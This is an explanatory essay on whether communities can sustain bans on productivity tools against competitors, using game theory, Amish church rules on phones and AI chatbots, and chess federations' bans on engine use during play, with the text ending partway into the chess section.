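# Can communities keep refusing productivity technologies under competitive pressure?

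## Why a useful tool is hard to refuse when rivals use it

Some communities forbid their members to use technologies that would save labour or improve results, even though the people around them use them. Old Order Amish congregations in North America do not allow members to own cars. Chess federations bar players from consulting a computer during a game, and Hollywood's screenwriters have bargained for limits on how studios may use artificial intelligence (AI). Long before computers, craft guilds fought over looms and fishing communities fought over boats and gear. Some of these restrictions have lasted for generations, while others collapsed or survived only on paper. These cases matter now because AI systems can make many decisions faster and more cheaply than people, and an organisation that keeps a person in charge of such decisions has to compete with organisations that do not.

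Five terms make the cases comparable. *Abstention* is a group's decision not to use an available tool that would raise its members' output or results, as when members of a quilting circle sew by hand although they all own sewing machines. *Competitive pressure* is the loss of income, rank or members that abstainers suffer when rivals use the tool, as when a restaurant that refuses online orders loses Friday customers to a competitor across the road. The quilters feel no such pressure, so their abstention needs little explaining. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant competitors that a restriction binds. If three of a town's four barbers agree to take no online bookings, coverage is three quarters. *Detectability* is the chance that somebody notices a breach and can prove it. It is high for a forbidden leaf blower, which the whole street hears, and low for looking up crossword answers, which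 leaves no trace in the finished puzzle. *Nominal compliance* means obeying the wording of a restriction while using the tool for work that the restriction was supposed to reserve for people, as when an entrant in a home-baking contest stirs an egg into a packet mix.

### Two producers and one tool

Suppose two producers, A and B, sell the same goods in the same town, and a new tool would let either produce more cheaply. Each producer's earnings per period depend on which of them use the tool.

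| | B holds back | B uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A uses the tool** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B holds back, A earns 10 by holding back too and 14 by using the tool. If B uses the tool, A earns 4 by holding back and 7 by using it. A therefore earns more with the tool whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both adopt it and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10 each by holding back. A will adopt even if it foresees this outcome, because holding back alone would reduce its earnings from 7 to 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and economists who study doping in sport use a version of it with drugs in place of the tool.

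Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) apply the same logic to AI and jobs in *The AI Layoff Trap*, which models firms whose workers are also the sector's customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but all firms share the lost spending equally, so with seven firms each bears only a seventh of the loss it causes. If, for illustration, AI does a task for 30 percent of the wage and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, firms in a highly competitive market automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profits. If displaced workers instead move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would enforce itself, but this conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that firms choose only once.

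### What can hold an agreement together

Real producers usually compete again next year. Suppose that A and B agree to hold back, and that each will use the tool forever once the other has broken the agreement. A producer who breaks it gains 4 now (14 instead of 10) but loses 3 in every later period (7 instead of 10). Producers give each period δ times the weight of the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is lower for those who are impatient or doubt that they will still be in business. With this weighting, the later losses add up to 3δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is worthwhile when this sum is at least 4, which requires a δ of at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

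That calculation assumes B notices the breach at once. If B needs two periods to find out, A gains the extra 4 twice before the punishment starts, and the threshold rises to about 0.76. A better tool also raises the threshold. If a lone user could earn 15 instead of 14, δ would have to reach 5/8 even if B noticed immediately.

Reaching the threshold makes restraint possible but does not make it likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played games of this kind, most of them with a known chance of another round. By the seventh game, about 49 percent of players opened by cooperating where the theory allowed lasting cooperation, against 14 percent where it did not, so about half defected from the start even under favourable conditions. One reason is doubt about the other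 player, since whoever holds back alone gets the worst payoff in the table. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore consider a stricter condition, that cooperating must be the better bet even for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. For A and B this raises the threshold from 4/7 to 0.7. In the experiments, cooperation between the two thresholds stayed close to its level in games played only once. The formula shows why. With δ at 0.6, A should hold back only if at least 86 percent sure that B will do the same, but with δ at 0.9, being 12 percent sure is enough.

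Each player in these experiments had only one partner to watch. In some experiments, players received only unreliable reports of what their partner had done. Many still began by cooperating and tended to forgive an apparent breach or two, but in some of these settings cooperation did not last. People in larger groups have more to keep track of. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) stresses that the scope for cooperation depends on what information people have and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

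A group can also punish breaches directly. Suppose A and B belong to an association that catches one breach in ten. A fine then costs a cheat, on average, a tenth of its face value. Since a breach brings in 4, the fine must be more than 40 to deter cheating, or four periods' income for an honest member. Stigler (1974) makes the same calculation for crime in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, where a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters, as a first approximation, as much as a certain loss of $100.

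Very large fines have drawbacks. Stigler argues that heavy penalties for small offences leave nothing extra to deter large ones, so a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Mistaken convictions also weaken deterrence by reducing the reward for honesty. If the association catches one cheat in ten but wrongly fines one honest member in twenty, cheating raises the chance of a fine by only five percentage points, and the fine has to exceed 80 to deter it. People also may not weigh punishments as this arithmetic assumes. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US National Institute of Justice, rates the certainty of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than the punishment itself. A fine of 40 with a one-in-ten chance of discovery therefore probably deters less than a fine of 8 with an even chance, although the expected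 fine is the same. The research concerns crime, not trade rules, but it suggests that a group trying to police a hidden tool cannot make up for poor detection just by raising the penalty.

### Competitors outside the agreement

So far the agreement has covered everyone. Now we add an outsider who is not bound by it and uses the tool. For simplicity, we assume the outsider affects members exactly as a tool-using rival did in the table, so a member who abstains earns 4 and a member who adopts earns 7.

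When A and B were alone, the threat behind their agreement was a return to general use of the tool, which would have cut each member's income from 10 to 7. With the outsider in the market, general use would raise it from 4 to 7, so the threat no longer deters them, however patient they are. A fine works only on members who stay to pay it. Members will now keep refusing the tool only if doing so brings each of them something worth more than 3 per period. That could be a subsidy, customers who pay extra for goods made without the tool, or belonging itself, which the club-goods theory of strict churches treats as a benefit that a group can keep for its committed members.

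Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, asked how small a coalition can be and still leave its members better off restraining themselves together than if nobody did. Above that size the coalition can be worth joining, although those who stay out still do better than those who join. The size needed depends on how much outsiders can undo. Ship owners who want a lighthouse need enough contributors to spread the cost, and it matters little how many others use it for free. For whalers who want to preserve whales, the number outside the agreement is critical, because if enough whalers are unrestrained, no group gains by restraining itself, however large it is. Limits on productivity tools in an open market look more like the whaling case, because every additional outsider can take customers.

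### Contests and production

The table shows only what A and B earn. Whether their restraint is good for the rest of society depends on where the money goes when each one's earnings fall from 10 to 7.

In a *contest*, meaning a competition for rank, a tool that everyone uses leaves the order of finish roughly unchanged. The fall from 10 to 7 is then the money and effort each competitor spends, or the bodily risk each takes, for an advantage that rivals cancel. Schelling's example was ice hockey, where many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told *Newsweek* in 1969 that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did so because "the other guys don't" wear one, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour such a rule when they vote in secret. Fear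 of ridicule and vanity also kept helmets off, so the example is not purely one of competitive advantage, but it does show people wanting a rule that they would not follow on their own.

When all producers use a tool, the gains go to buyers rather than cancelling out, because more goods reach the market and their price falls. The standard account of this process is the agricultural treadmill, a theory of the late 1950s. Willard Cochrane, in *The Supply Control Route*, traced the low incomes of American farmers to rapid technical progress, competition among a great many producers, and a demand for food that hardly responds to price. A single farmer cannot influence the price of wheat but can cut costs with a new machine or seed. The first to do so make a good profit because they still sell at the old price. As others follow, total output grows and the price drops. Cochrane put the price elasticity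 of food at about 0.2, which means that the price must fall by about 10 percent for people to buy 2 percent more. A harvest 2 percent larger therefore earns farmers as a group about 8 percent less. By this stage the new method brings no special profit, and farmers without it must sell at the lower price while their costs remain high. The cycle repeats with the next innovation. The international agricultural assessment on the Weltagrarbericht site describes how each round ends, with farmers who cannot adopt dropping out and those who remain taking over their resources.

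The long-run figures fit this account. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, farm output roughly tripled between 1948 and 2023, while farm labour fell by 76 percent and total inputs barely grew. Gardner (2006), in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, reports that the real price consumers pay for farm products fell by half over the century. The USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth* notes that cheaper food helps poor households most, because they spend more of their income on it. Gardner also finds that the treadmill did not impoverish everyone on it, since the farms still operating in 2000 had far more income and wealth than farms in the supposed golden age early in the century, even relative to the rest of the population. The two-producer game misses this because it keeps both producers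 in business, whereas in American farming much of the loss fell on the people who left.

Many activities mix contest and production. A scientist who writes grant applications with AI competes for a fixed pot of money, but the research that the money pays for is production. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, too, each firm hopes that better AI will win it a larger market share, and these gains cancel once all the firms have the better AI.

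### Whose interests a refusal serves

An agreement not to use a tool keeps prices higher if universal use would have lowered them. To buyers, A and B at 10 each are a cartel. This is a fair objection to many refusals, because they protect people already established in the trade and harm both customers and the newcomers who would have used the tool to enter it.

Cochrane argued that farmers could restrain output only "by regulating themselves through group action". He proposed that the government set a national sales quota for each main product and give farmers tradable certificates for their shares, probably based on past production. He openly called this a "grant of monopoly power". He accepted that the benefits would raise land prices and expected the certificates to acquire a price too, so later entrants would have to pay for advantages that established farmers had received free. He defended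 the scheme by arguing that farmers would gain stability and that political pressure would bring food prices down if profits became excessive. Buyers would therefore have to rely on their influence in Congress. The scheme did have one advantage over a ban on machinery, which is that it would limit sales but leave each farmer free to adopt any method that cut costs.

The objection is weaker in a contest, where outsiders often gain little when competitors escalate. It is weaker still where general use of a tool harms something everyone relies on. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes such a case. Systems that generate text or images make their users more productive, but developers train later systems on data that includes this output, which can make those systems less accurate and less varied. The paper concludes that, without intervention,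 adoption that makes sense for each user will reduce collective welfare. This result is theoretical, and better selection of training data might be the intervention needed. But if it holds, restraint would benefit the public as well as the people who exercise it.

The same questions therefore apply to each case. Whom does the restriction bind, and which competitors does it leave free? Can anyone see and prove a breach? How much would a member gain at that moment by adopting the technology instead of abstaining? What do members get in return for abstaining, and who pays for it? Can they leave? If leaving is easy, a restriction that lasts must give most of those who keep it more than they give up, but if leaving means losing a livelihood or a family, the restriction may last for a long time even when it doesn't.

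## The Amish: churches that review each technology

The Amish are a Christian group that broke away from other Swiss Anabaptists in 1693 and now lives almost entirely in the United States and Canada. Anabaptists baptise only people old enough to choose a church for themselves. Amish church members travel by horse and buggy, dress plainly and speak a German dialect at home. Their churches forbid or restrict many tools that their neighbours use at work, including cars, tractors, mains electricity and computers. Amish families own their farms and businesses privately and sell much of what they make to outsiders, so they compete with firms that use these tools.

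### How a congregation decides

An Amish congregation, or district, generally has 20 to 40 households, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), and North America had 3,285 districts in June 2026. Members worship every two weeks in somebody's house or barn, and a district splits when it outgrows these buildings. No national body makes rules for the districts. Each has its own *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules on dress, family life and technology. Districts with similar rules form loose alliances called affiliations.

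Twice a year, before communion, members meet to review the Ordnung. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains that these meetings mostly reaffirm existing custom and that anyone who wants a change must justify it. Every baptised man and woman has a vote. Choy (2016), in *Religion and the Family*, adds that the rules require unanimous agreement, so in principle one objector can keep an old ban in place. The bishop who leads the district cannot decide alone, but he controls the agenda and can delay a vote on something new or quietly overlook its spread.

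When nobody has ruled on a device, someone starts using it, others watch, and years may pass before the members decide. In Nolt's example, a district reaffirms its ban on telephones in the home without saying how far away a shared phone must stand. One family might put it at the end of the lane and another in the shop beside the house. After some months or years, the church either gets used to the arrangement or asks the families who interpreted the rule most loosely to be stricter. These informal trials let a church see how a technology affects its members before it decides. They also favour whatever spreads quickly, because the longer people use a device, the more of their income is likely to depend on it.

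The main concern in these discussions is whether a technology makes people independent of one another, more than whether it is efficient. One bishop defended the horse to Nolt because it gets tired and its owner has to stop: "Man was not designed to work twenty-four hours a day." Many churches therefore distinguish between using a thing and owning it. A member who may not own a car may hire a driver, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. Some Amish business owners have a non-Amish partner with a 51 percent stake, which allows the firm to operate well outside the Ordnung. This partnership comes close to complying in name only, although the Amish partner does give up control. Having to hire a driver restricts members more than it seems to, because every trip costs money and takes planning, which gives them a reason to stay near home.

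The rules also loosen with distance from the home. Most Amish schools have a clock, a stove, a hand pump for water and little else. Homes have somewhat more technology, barns and workshops have more than homes, and building sites elsewhere have the most. A church that forbids power tools in a member's home workshop may let a contractor use them on outsiders' houses. Nolt attributes this pattern to the importance of the home, where children grow up and the congregation worships. The rules are therefore loosest where Amish workers compete most directly with other firms.

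### The telephone since 1910

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. They disconnected them together in 1910, after a series of quarrels over gossip spread by phone. The church had concluded that telephones remove dress, body language and silence from conversation. Because phones were still sometimes useful, families built shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved their phones closer to their shops, but many still accepted limits that no competitor would. Some Amish shops have advertised a "best time to call" of 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone.

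Mobile phones reopened the question in the early 1990s, when Amish builders began carrying them on new housing developments that had no landlines yet. Many people saw them as an extension of the business phones their churches already allowed. The case for them grew stronger around the recession of 2009, when businesses competed harder for customers and more owners said they could not make a living without a mobile phone. But by then the phones could take pictures and send texts, and after 2007 they also offered fast access to the internet, which the churches had long rejected along with television.

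Supporters argued that the phones stayed at work and that several subcontractors could share one. Critics, some of them business owners, thought the internet connection mattered more. In 2014 Amish parents in Lancaster asked a businessman who had given up his own mobile phone to speak to their teenagers about it. He told them that people cannot make consistently good choices alone, which is why the church makes them together. Nolt infers that an internet phone makes choices private and invisible, and so removes them from the church's discussion. Neighbours can see a car in the yard or a power line running to a house, but a smartphone fits in a pocket and is harder to detect. By 2014 many of the young people in Lancaster had mobile phones, and so did a good number of their parents.

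Some churches responded by changing the device. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, which draws on fieldwork that began in 2012, describes the black-box phone, a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. About 100 construction crews left one settlement every day and needed to make calls, while several ministers wanted members to give up their mobile phones. A crew could transport the black-box phone in a plywood case and power it from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It cannot send texts or go online, it is too bulky to carry around, and the whole crew shares it and can hear the calls. Nolt found that people in some districts in parts of Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had exchanged their mobile phones for a similar box that works with an old-fashioned cordless handset. These districts accepted that people might bring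 the new phones into their homes more easily, but the phones are harder to hide than mobile phones.

Economists consider heavy fines when rule-breaking is hard to detect. The churches instead left the penalty unchanged and offered a substitute that met the business need in full view of other people. Allen Hoover, a member of a Mennonite group that also drives buggies, did something similar for computers in 2005 with the Classic Word Processor, which handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no internet connection, sound or games. Hoover told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that sales were perhaps 400 a year. Some communities banned it because they thought it was too close to an ordinary computer.

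Even with the substitutes, some Amish break the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church had a rule against it. One of Ems's closest contacts, a minister, used a smartphone and had a Facebook account. Ems regards such cases as room for personal judgement within a continuing conversation, but they would also be expected if the rules were weakening. A survey of 40 Amish women in Lancaster County, cited in Anabaptist Historians' *Digital Mennonites*, suggests stronger observance. None of the women had a smartphone, and only 8 percent had ever browsed the internet. However, the sample was small and the women may have underreported using a device their church disapproves of, so the survey cannot show how common smartphones are. Practice also varies widely. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, mobile phones had been fairly common for at least a decade by 2015, while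 the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York will not speak into a telephone and instead ask neighbours to make calls for them.

In most churches, the restriction is much narrower than it was in 1910. It began as a ban on telephones in the home, and in many places it is now a ban on private devices that connect to the internet.

### From farms to shops

The Amish population has grown quickly under these rules. Elizabethtown College puts it at 421,200 adults and children in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. At least 85 percent of Amish children join the church as young adults, and almost no outsiders join.

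Large families would produce growth on this scale even if the rules were bad for business or unpopular with members. Amish couples have five or more children on average. With five children, each couple is replaced by 4.25 members if 85 percent of the children stay, and by three if only 60 percent do. The count also covers only horse-and-buggy groups, which excludes car-driving groups such as the Beachy Amish. A congregation that adopted the car would drop out of the figures, so the ban on cars survives partly by definition.

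Income is a more direct test of whether the Amish can withstand competitive pressure, and in farming many of them could not. For much of the twentieth century, most households lived from small farms that they worked with horses. Kraybill, Nolt and Wesner (2010) report in *Amish enterprise* that many gave up farming because horse-powered farms could not compete with highly mechanised ones and because young people could not afford land, cattle and equipment. Rising land prices near growing towns added to the problem. The Amish had left Cochrane's treadmill by limiting machinery, but they still had to sell at the prices it produced. By 2009 more than half of households earned their main income outside farming, mostly in Amish-owned businesses with fewer than a dozen employees. Many churches kept their limits on tractors while their members left farming, the trade in which those limits cost them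 the most income.

The new businesses make furniture, sheds and quilts, build houses, or sell groceries and hardware. They need less capital than a farm and can employ relatives close to home. Kraybill and colleagues identified about 9,000 such businesses and interviewed 161 owners in 23 settlements. About a third of the businesses sell mainly to other Amish people, supplying goods such as buggies and gas appliances. Another third sell only to outsiders, and the rest sell to both. Some have found buyers who value work that mechanised rivals cannot easily copy, such as the quilts and handmade furniture sold in tourist areas.

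Fewer than 10 percent of Amish businesses fail in their first five years, according to Kraybill and colleagues, compared with about half of small businesses in the United States. The two figures are probably not directly comparable, and the true gap is likely to be smaller. National figures usually count every business that closes, including those whose owners retired or found a better job. Kraybill and colleagues left out businesses with annual sales below $10,000, which excludes the most marginal ventures. Amish firms are also concentrated in a few trades where family members often work without pay, and an owner with eight years of schooling may keep going through a bad year because few other jobs are available. Still, if Amish restrictions were crippling in these trades, far more than a tenth of the businesses should be failing.

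Outsiders help to make the restrictions easier to keep. Federal law exempts the Amish from the public pension system (Social Security) and government health insurance, so they do not have to pay for programmes that their churches expect them to refuse. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court exempted them from state schooling laws, which allows their children to leave school at 14. The churches replace some public support with their own. In each district, a deacon manages a fund for members in difficulty, and richer members may have to make interest-free loans to those buying a house or starting a business. Choy finds it unclear whether this amounts to more or less insurance than other Americans have. Amish firms also depend on outsiders who use the technology. Non-Amish drivers take crews to work, and some Amish cooperatives hire non-Amish managers because they can use vehicles,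 electricity and computers.

### Two economic explanations of costly rules

Two economic theories of strict churches disagree about what benefit makes up for the income that members give up, and about who receives it.

The older one comes from the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who in 1992 described a church as a club whose members produce a benefit for one another, such as lively worship or help in hard times. When a household sends a helper to a barn raising, it loses a day's work, and nearly all the benefit goes to somebody else. If every household considers only its own gain, too few will help, although all would be better off if everyone did. The church could demand more effort, but enthusiasm and kindness are hard to measure. It can instead forbid some of the other ways people might spend their time and money. Without a television or a car, members give up less by spending an evening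 with the congregation, so they contribute more. Iannaccone showed that in some circumstances all members gain from such rules. People who care little about the church also find the rules too burdensome and stay away, so the congregation does not have to support members who take its help and give little back.

Choy argues that Amish rules mainly serve parents. In this model, parents want their children's time and care, and also want to leave them property. They would like to make the inheritance depend on the care, but children know that loving parents will provide even for a neglectful child, so the threat to disinherit them for neglect is empty. Nor will parents report a neglectful child to the church for punishment. The church cannot see how much care children give, but it can easily see whether they have left, and it can make the threat to disinherit those who leave believable by putting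 pressure on their parents. For children who stay, the limits on schooling and technology reduce what they can earn per hour, so they give up less income when they spend time with their parents.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a son working full time could earn 100 outside the church but only 60 inside it. If he leaves, he earns 100 and inherits nothing. If he stays, he spends a quarter of his time caring for his parents, so he earns only 45. Leaving aside everything else he might value, he will stay if the inheritance is worth more than 55. Children of richer parents are therefore more likely to stay. If the church also shuns people who leave, and being shunned is as bad for him as losing 20, an inheritance of just over 35 is enough to keep him.

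Choy considers the arrangement wasteful. If families could make binding promises that tied the inheritance directly to care, nobody would need to hold down the son's earnings. In the same example, he could give his parents the same quarter of his time and earn 75 with modern tools instead of 45. The lost 30 goes to no one. Economists call this a deadweight loss, and in the model it leaves both generations worse off than they would be with such promises. Parents accept it because they would otherwise have no leverage over their children.

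To test the model, Choy combined property-tax records with church directories that list nearly every Amish household in the Holmes County settlement in Ohio, except the Swartzentrubers. Of the 3,611 children in the data, who were between 8 and 16 in 1988, about 15 percent had left the church by 2010. As the model predicts, children of richer parents left less often. Choy reports that doubling the value of the parents' buildings reduces the chance of leaving by 5 percentage points, although the estimated coefficient implies about 3.6 points if the calculation uses natural logarithms. The value of the parents' property had no visible connection with whether a child moved away, meaning to another settlement for those who stayed Amish and out of Ohio for those who left the church. Choy expected this, because the church does not punish moving and so does not help parents prevent it. But Choy concedes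 that wealthy parents may make a move easier to afford, which could hide a tendency for wealth to keep children nearby.

The data contain no wills and no record of the time anyone spent caring for parents, so the central mechanism remains an inference. Richer children may also stay because a successful family business is worth more to someone who keeps access to Amish workers, lenders and customers, whether or not the parents threaten anything. Choy rejects this explanation, arguing that Amish rules must hold down the return on any investment, but the low failure rate of Amish businesses makes it more plausible than Choy allows. The link between wealth and staying is clear only among farmers' children. For other children, the estimate is less than half as large and could easily be zero. Since many families have left farming, inheritance may do less to keep today's children in the church than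 it did for those born in the 1970s.

Choy's more striking comparison is with the Hutterites, who are also Anabaptists with a similar history and similar beliefs, but who live in colonies of 70 to 150 people and own everything in common. Hutterites drive cars and use computerised farm equipment, but they restrict family life. Children spend most of the day in the colony's kindergarten from the age of two and sit apart from their parents at meals. Choy's theory would predict this, because a colony that shares its output has no reason to make work less productive and some reason to stop families from working for themselves rather than the colony. Two groups are too few to establish the theory, and these two differ in other ways. But the comparison does show that a belief in humility and separation from the world need not lead to a ban on productive machinery.

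The two theories also differ over who should find strict churches attractive. Choy takes Iannaccone's theory to imply that they should appeal most to the poor, who gain most from mutual help. But in Holmes County, the children of poorer parents were more likely to leave. Choy accepts that real churches probably encourage both kinds of giving. The published version, *Religious rules as a means of strengthening family ties* (Choy, 2020), still treats cooperation within families as a central function of the rules in many religious communities.

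### Whether strictness keeps members

Stricter Amish churches lose fewer of their children. In *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, Hickey (2011) cites figures from Charles Hurst and David McConnell for three Ohio affiliations in 2005. The Andy Weaver Amish, the strictest, kept 97 percent of their young people, the Old Order kept 86 percent, and the New Order, the least strict, kept 60 percent. Hickey suggests that young people from strict groups are less prepared for life outside and more afraid of it, partly because their elders teach them that leaving leads to hell.

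The three affiliations differ in their use of shunning as well as in their rules on technology. Shunning is the penalty that Amish churches impose on baptised members who break the rules and refuse to repent. Other members may not eat with a shunned person or accept gifts from one. The Andy Weaver churches permanently shun any member who leaves, unless the person returns, although they are somewhat lenient with those who join another Amish group. Old Order practice varies, but members who become Mennonites are usually not shunned. The New Order does not shun those who join another "Bible-believing church".

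Choy's Holmes County data show the same ranking. After adjusting for the parents' property, the father's occupation, and the child's age and sex, Choy finds that New Order children were about 29 percentage points more likely to leave than Andy Weaver children, and Old Order children about 8 points more likely. Choy attributes the differences to shunning, but the adjustment cannot confirm this because the affiliation that shuns most also restricts technology most. The Lancaster churches offer a way to separate the two, since they shun as strictly as the Andy Weaver churches but allow more modern technology. Their retention should be close to 97 percent if shunning is what keeps people in, and noticeably lower if the limits on technology matter more.

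Choy also uses these figures to argue against the idea that demanding rules screen people out. If they did, the strictest churches should lose more people from at least some groups, but the Andy Weaver churches had the lowest rate of leaving among both boys and girls, farm and non-farm families, and richer and poorer families. Shunning complicates this test too, because strict rules might make half-committed people want to leave while the threat of being shunned keeps them in the church.

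The history of the Quakers gives some support to the view that it matters how much members lose by leaving. American Quakers in the early nineteenth century also dressed and spoke differently from their neighbours, and they disowned members who broke their rules. According to Hickey, many disowned members kept close ties with the community and found they had lost little. As young people left during the century, Quaker congregations either relaxed their rules or died out. Hickey does not attribute this to weak penalties alone. Quakers spoke English and lived much closer to the surrounding culture than the Amish do today, and historians have done little research on why individuals left.

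The New Order figure is in some ways the most informative of the three. Its members can join another church without being shunned, and 40 percent of their children leave. The other 60 percent stay in a church that forbids them to drive, even though the official penalty for leaving is slight. Many of them presumably find Amish life worth the restrictions. A retention rate of 97 percent in a church that shuns everyone who leaves is much weaker evidence of what its members would prefer.

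### Leavers and children

Families do not always apply shunning as strictly as the church requires. A former Swartzentruber man told Hurst and McConnell that his brothers would shun somebody in front of the whole family but not when they were alone. People who have left without being shunned often stay in touch with their parents and run errands for them by car. But Ems, who admires much about how the Amish handle technology, writes that shunning can be devastating.

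Young people can in principle avoid the penalty by leaving before baptism, which usually takes place in the late teens or early twenties. From about 16 they go through a period of "running around" (*Rumspringa*), free from supervision by their parents and the church, and afterwards decide whether to join. This makes membership more of a choice than infant baptism would. But by about 16 they have already been out of school for two years. The community also presses them to be baptised, and members of stricter churches may grow distant from those who refuse.

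In Choy's main sample, about 12 percent of girls had left the church by 2010, compared with 17.5 percent of boys. Choy's explanation is that boys learn trades that outside employers will pay for, while girls mainly learn to run a household. If that is right, the lower figure for girls reflects their worse prospects outside and is little evidence of how content they are.

No one can directly measure how much the limit on schooling adds to retention because, as Hickey points out, there is no group of Amish people with a high-school education to compare with the rest. In Choy's model, the limit helps sustain the system by lowering what a young person could earn with any tool, permitted or not. The exemption from Social Security may also increase retention, because parents without a public pension need their children more. Choy suggests that better public support in old age could speed up assimilation.

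Members do get a lot in return. A typical Amish adult of 35 has about 250 close relatives, counting in-laws and first cousins, who can supply labour, advice and customers. Amish families are not especially poor, either. The median Amish household in Choy's data owned buildings worth $60,729 in 1988, almost exactly the value of the median home in Ohio, although the Amish figure includes buildings other than homes. But these benefits go to people who stay, and much of the burden falls on the children whose schooling ends at 14, before they are old enough to agree to it.

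### Generative AI in Holmes County

AI text generators such as ChatGPT have now reached some of these churches. In May 2026, the journalist Erik German wrote in New York Magazine about the Wengerds, an extended Old Order family in Holmes County. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) reproduces the opening of his article. Daniel Wengerd, a business owner and minister, helped his congregation decide to forbid smartphones and social media and to allow flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and internet access with religious filters. He had also used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it did not sound like him.

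Most of the uses that German found were commercial. Dupré recounts in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that men in Holmes County use the chatbots to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, a cousin of Daniel's, owns a metal-fabrication company that employs about 30 people and does some work for state and federal government. He told German that if the firm had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." He was clearly describing competitive pressure to use digital communication in general, but he might well manage without the chatbot if he kept his email.

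The family's internet access is almost entirely confined to work, in keeping with the old practice of allowing more technology away from home. John Wengerd, who is 19 and sells chickens, said he could not lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he had no device there. According to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, his brother Lewis needed to research an excavating machine for his employer but had no computer, so he used his flip phone to call a number that connects callers to ChatGPT's voice. His church's ban on smartphones did not prevent this, because the service works over an ordinary telephone call.

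This weakens the method the churches used against mobile phones. A black-box phone's hardware cannot provide texting or internet access, but a chatbot that answers the telephone is available on any phone a church permits, including the one in the booth at the end of the lane. Chatbot use is also hard to detect, because a neighbour can see that a workshop has a computer but not which of the owner's emails a chatbot wrote.

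So far the number of users seems small. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have access to the web and that fewer than 10 percent of those who do have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000 people, that would be at most 2,000, or one in twenty. These are one historian's estimates, and they leave out anyone who has no internet connection but uses AI by telephone.

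## Chess: engines banned during play and used for everything else

Amish churches are only beginning to deal with chatbots, whose use is hard for neighbours to notice. Chess organisers have faced a similar problem for decades. A *chess engine* is a program that calculates chess moves. In 1997 IBM's engine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, and engines that anyone can download now play far better than any human. The International Chess Federation (FIDE), which runs the world championship and the international rating list, forbids players to consult an engine or any other source of advice during a game but lets them use engines freely before and after it.

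### What an engine is worth

Chess ratings give a rough measure of the temptation. Under the Elo system, a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) lists the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544. A grandmaster rated 2774, among the best players in the world, would be 770 points behind. The formula gives this player an expected score of 0.012, or about one point in a hundred games, which could be two draws and 98 losses. Engines earn their ratings against other engines and people earn theirs against people, so the two scales may not be comparable. If the true gap were 100 points smaller, the grandmaster would be expected to score about two points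 in a hundred games.

A player can cheat effectively by using an engine for only a few moves. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, measured the effect in games between two equally strong players, both simulated by Stockfish at a reduced setting. A full-strength version could replace a limited number of White's moves. Without replacements, White averaged 0.51 points per game, slightly over half because White moves first. Five replacements at random moments raised this only to 0.585. When the program replaced moves only where this would substantially improve White's prospects, one replacement raised the average to 0.67, two to 0.77, three to 0.85 and four to 0.91. By the Elo formula, one well-timed move was worth about 115 rating points and three nearly 300.

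Keren's program compared the strong move with the player's likely move at every turn, so it could identify when help mattered. A player who slips away to check a phone has to guess when to seek help, although an accomplice following the game with an engine would not. Keren has not yet tested the method on human players, whose mistakes may differ from those of a weakened engine.

### Evidence from devices and evidence from moves

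At in-person tournaments, organisers mainly try to keep devices away from players. FIDE's rules bar players from carrying a phone or other unapproved device in the playing venue, and arbiters (referees) may search them or scan them for electronics. Refusing a scan is itself an offence, and one player received a one-year ban for it. Some organisers also delay the broadcast of moves so that an accomplice elsewhere sees each position too late to help. The Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis introduced a 15-minute delay in 2022, after the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost a game and withdrew, and suspicions of cheating spread.

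A player's moves can provide evidence of cheating even when nobody finds a device. FIDE uses a statistical test developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. The test estimates how often an honest player with the suspect's rating would choose the same move as an engine, and checks whether the suspect did so much more often. The comparison is necessary because strong players often choose the engine's move without cheating.

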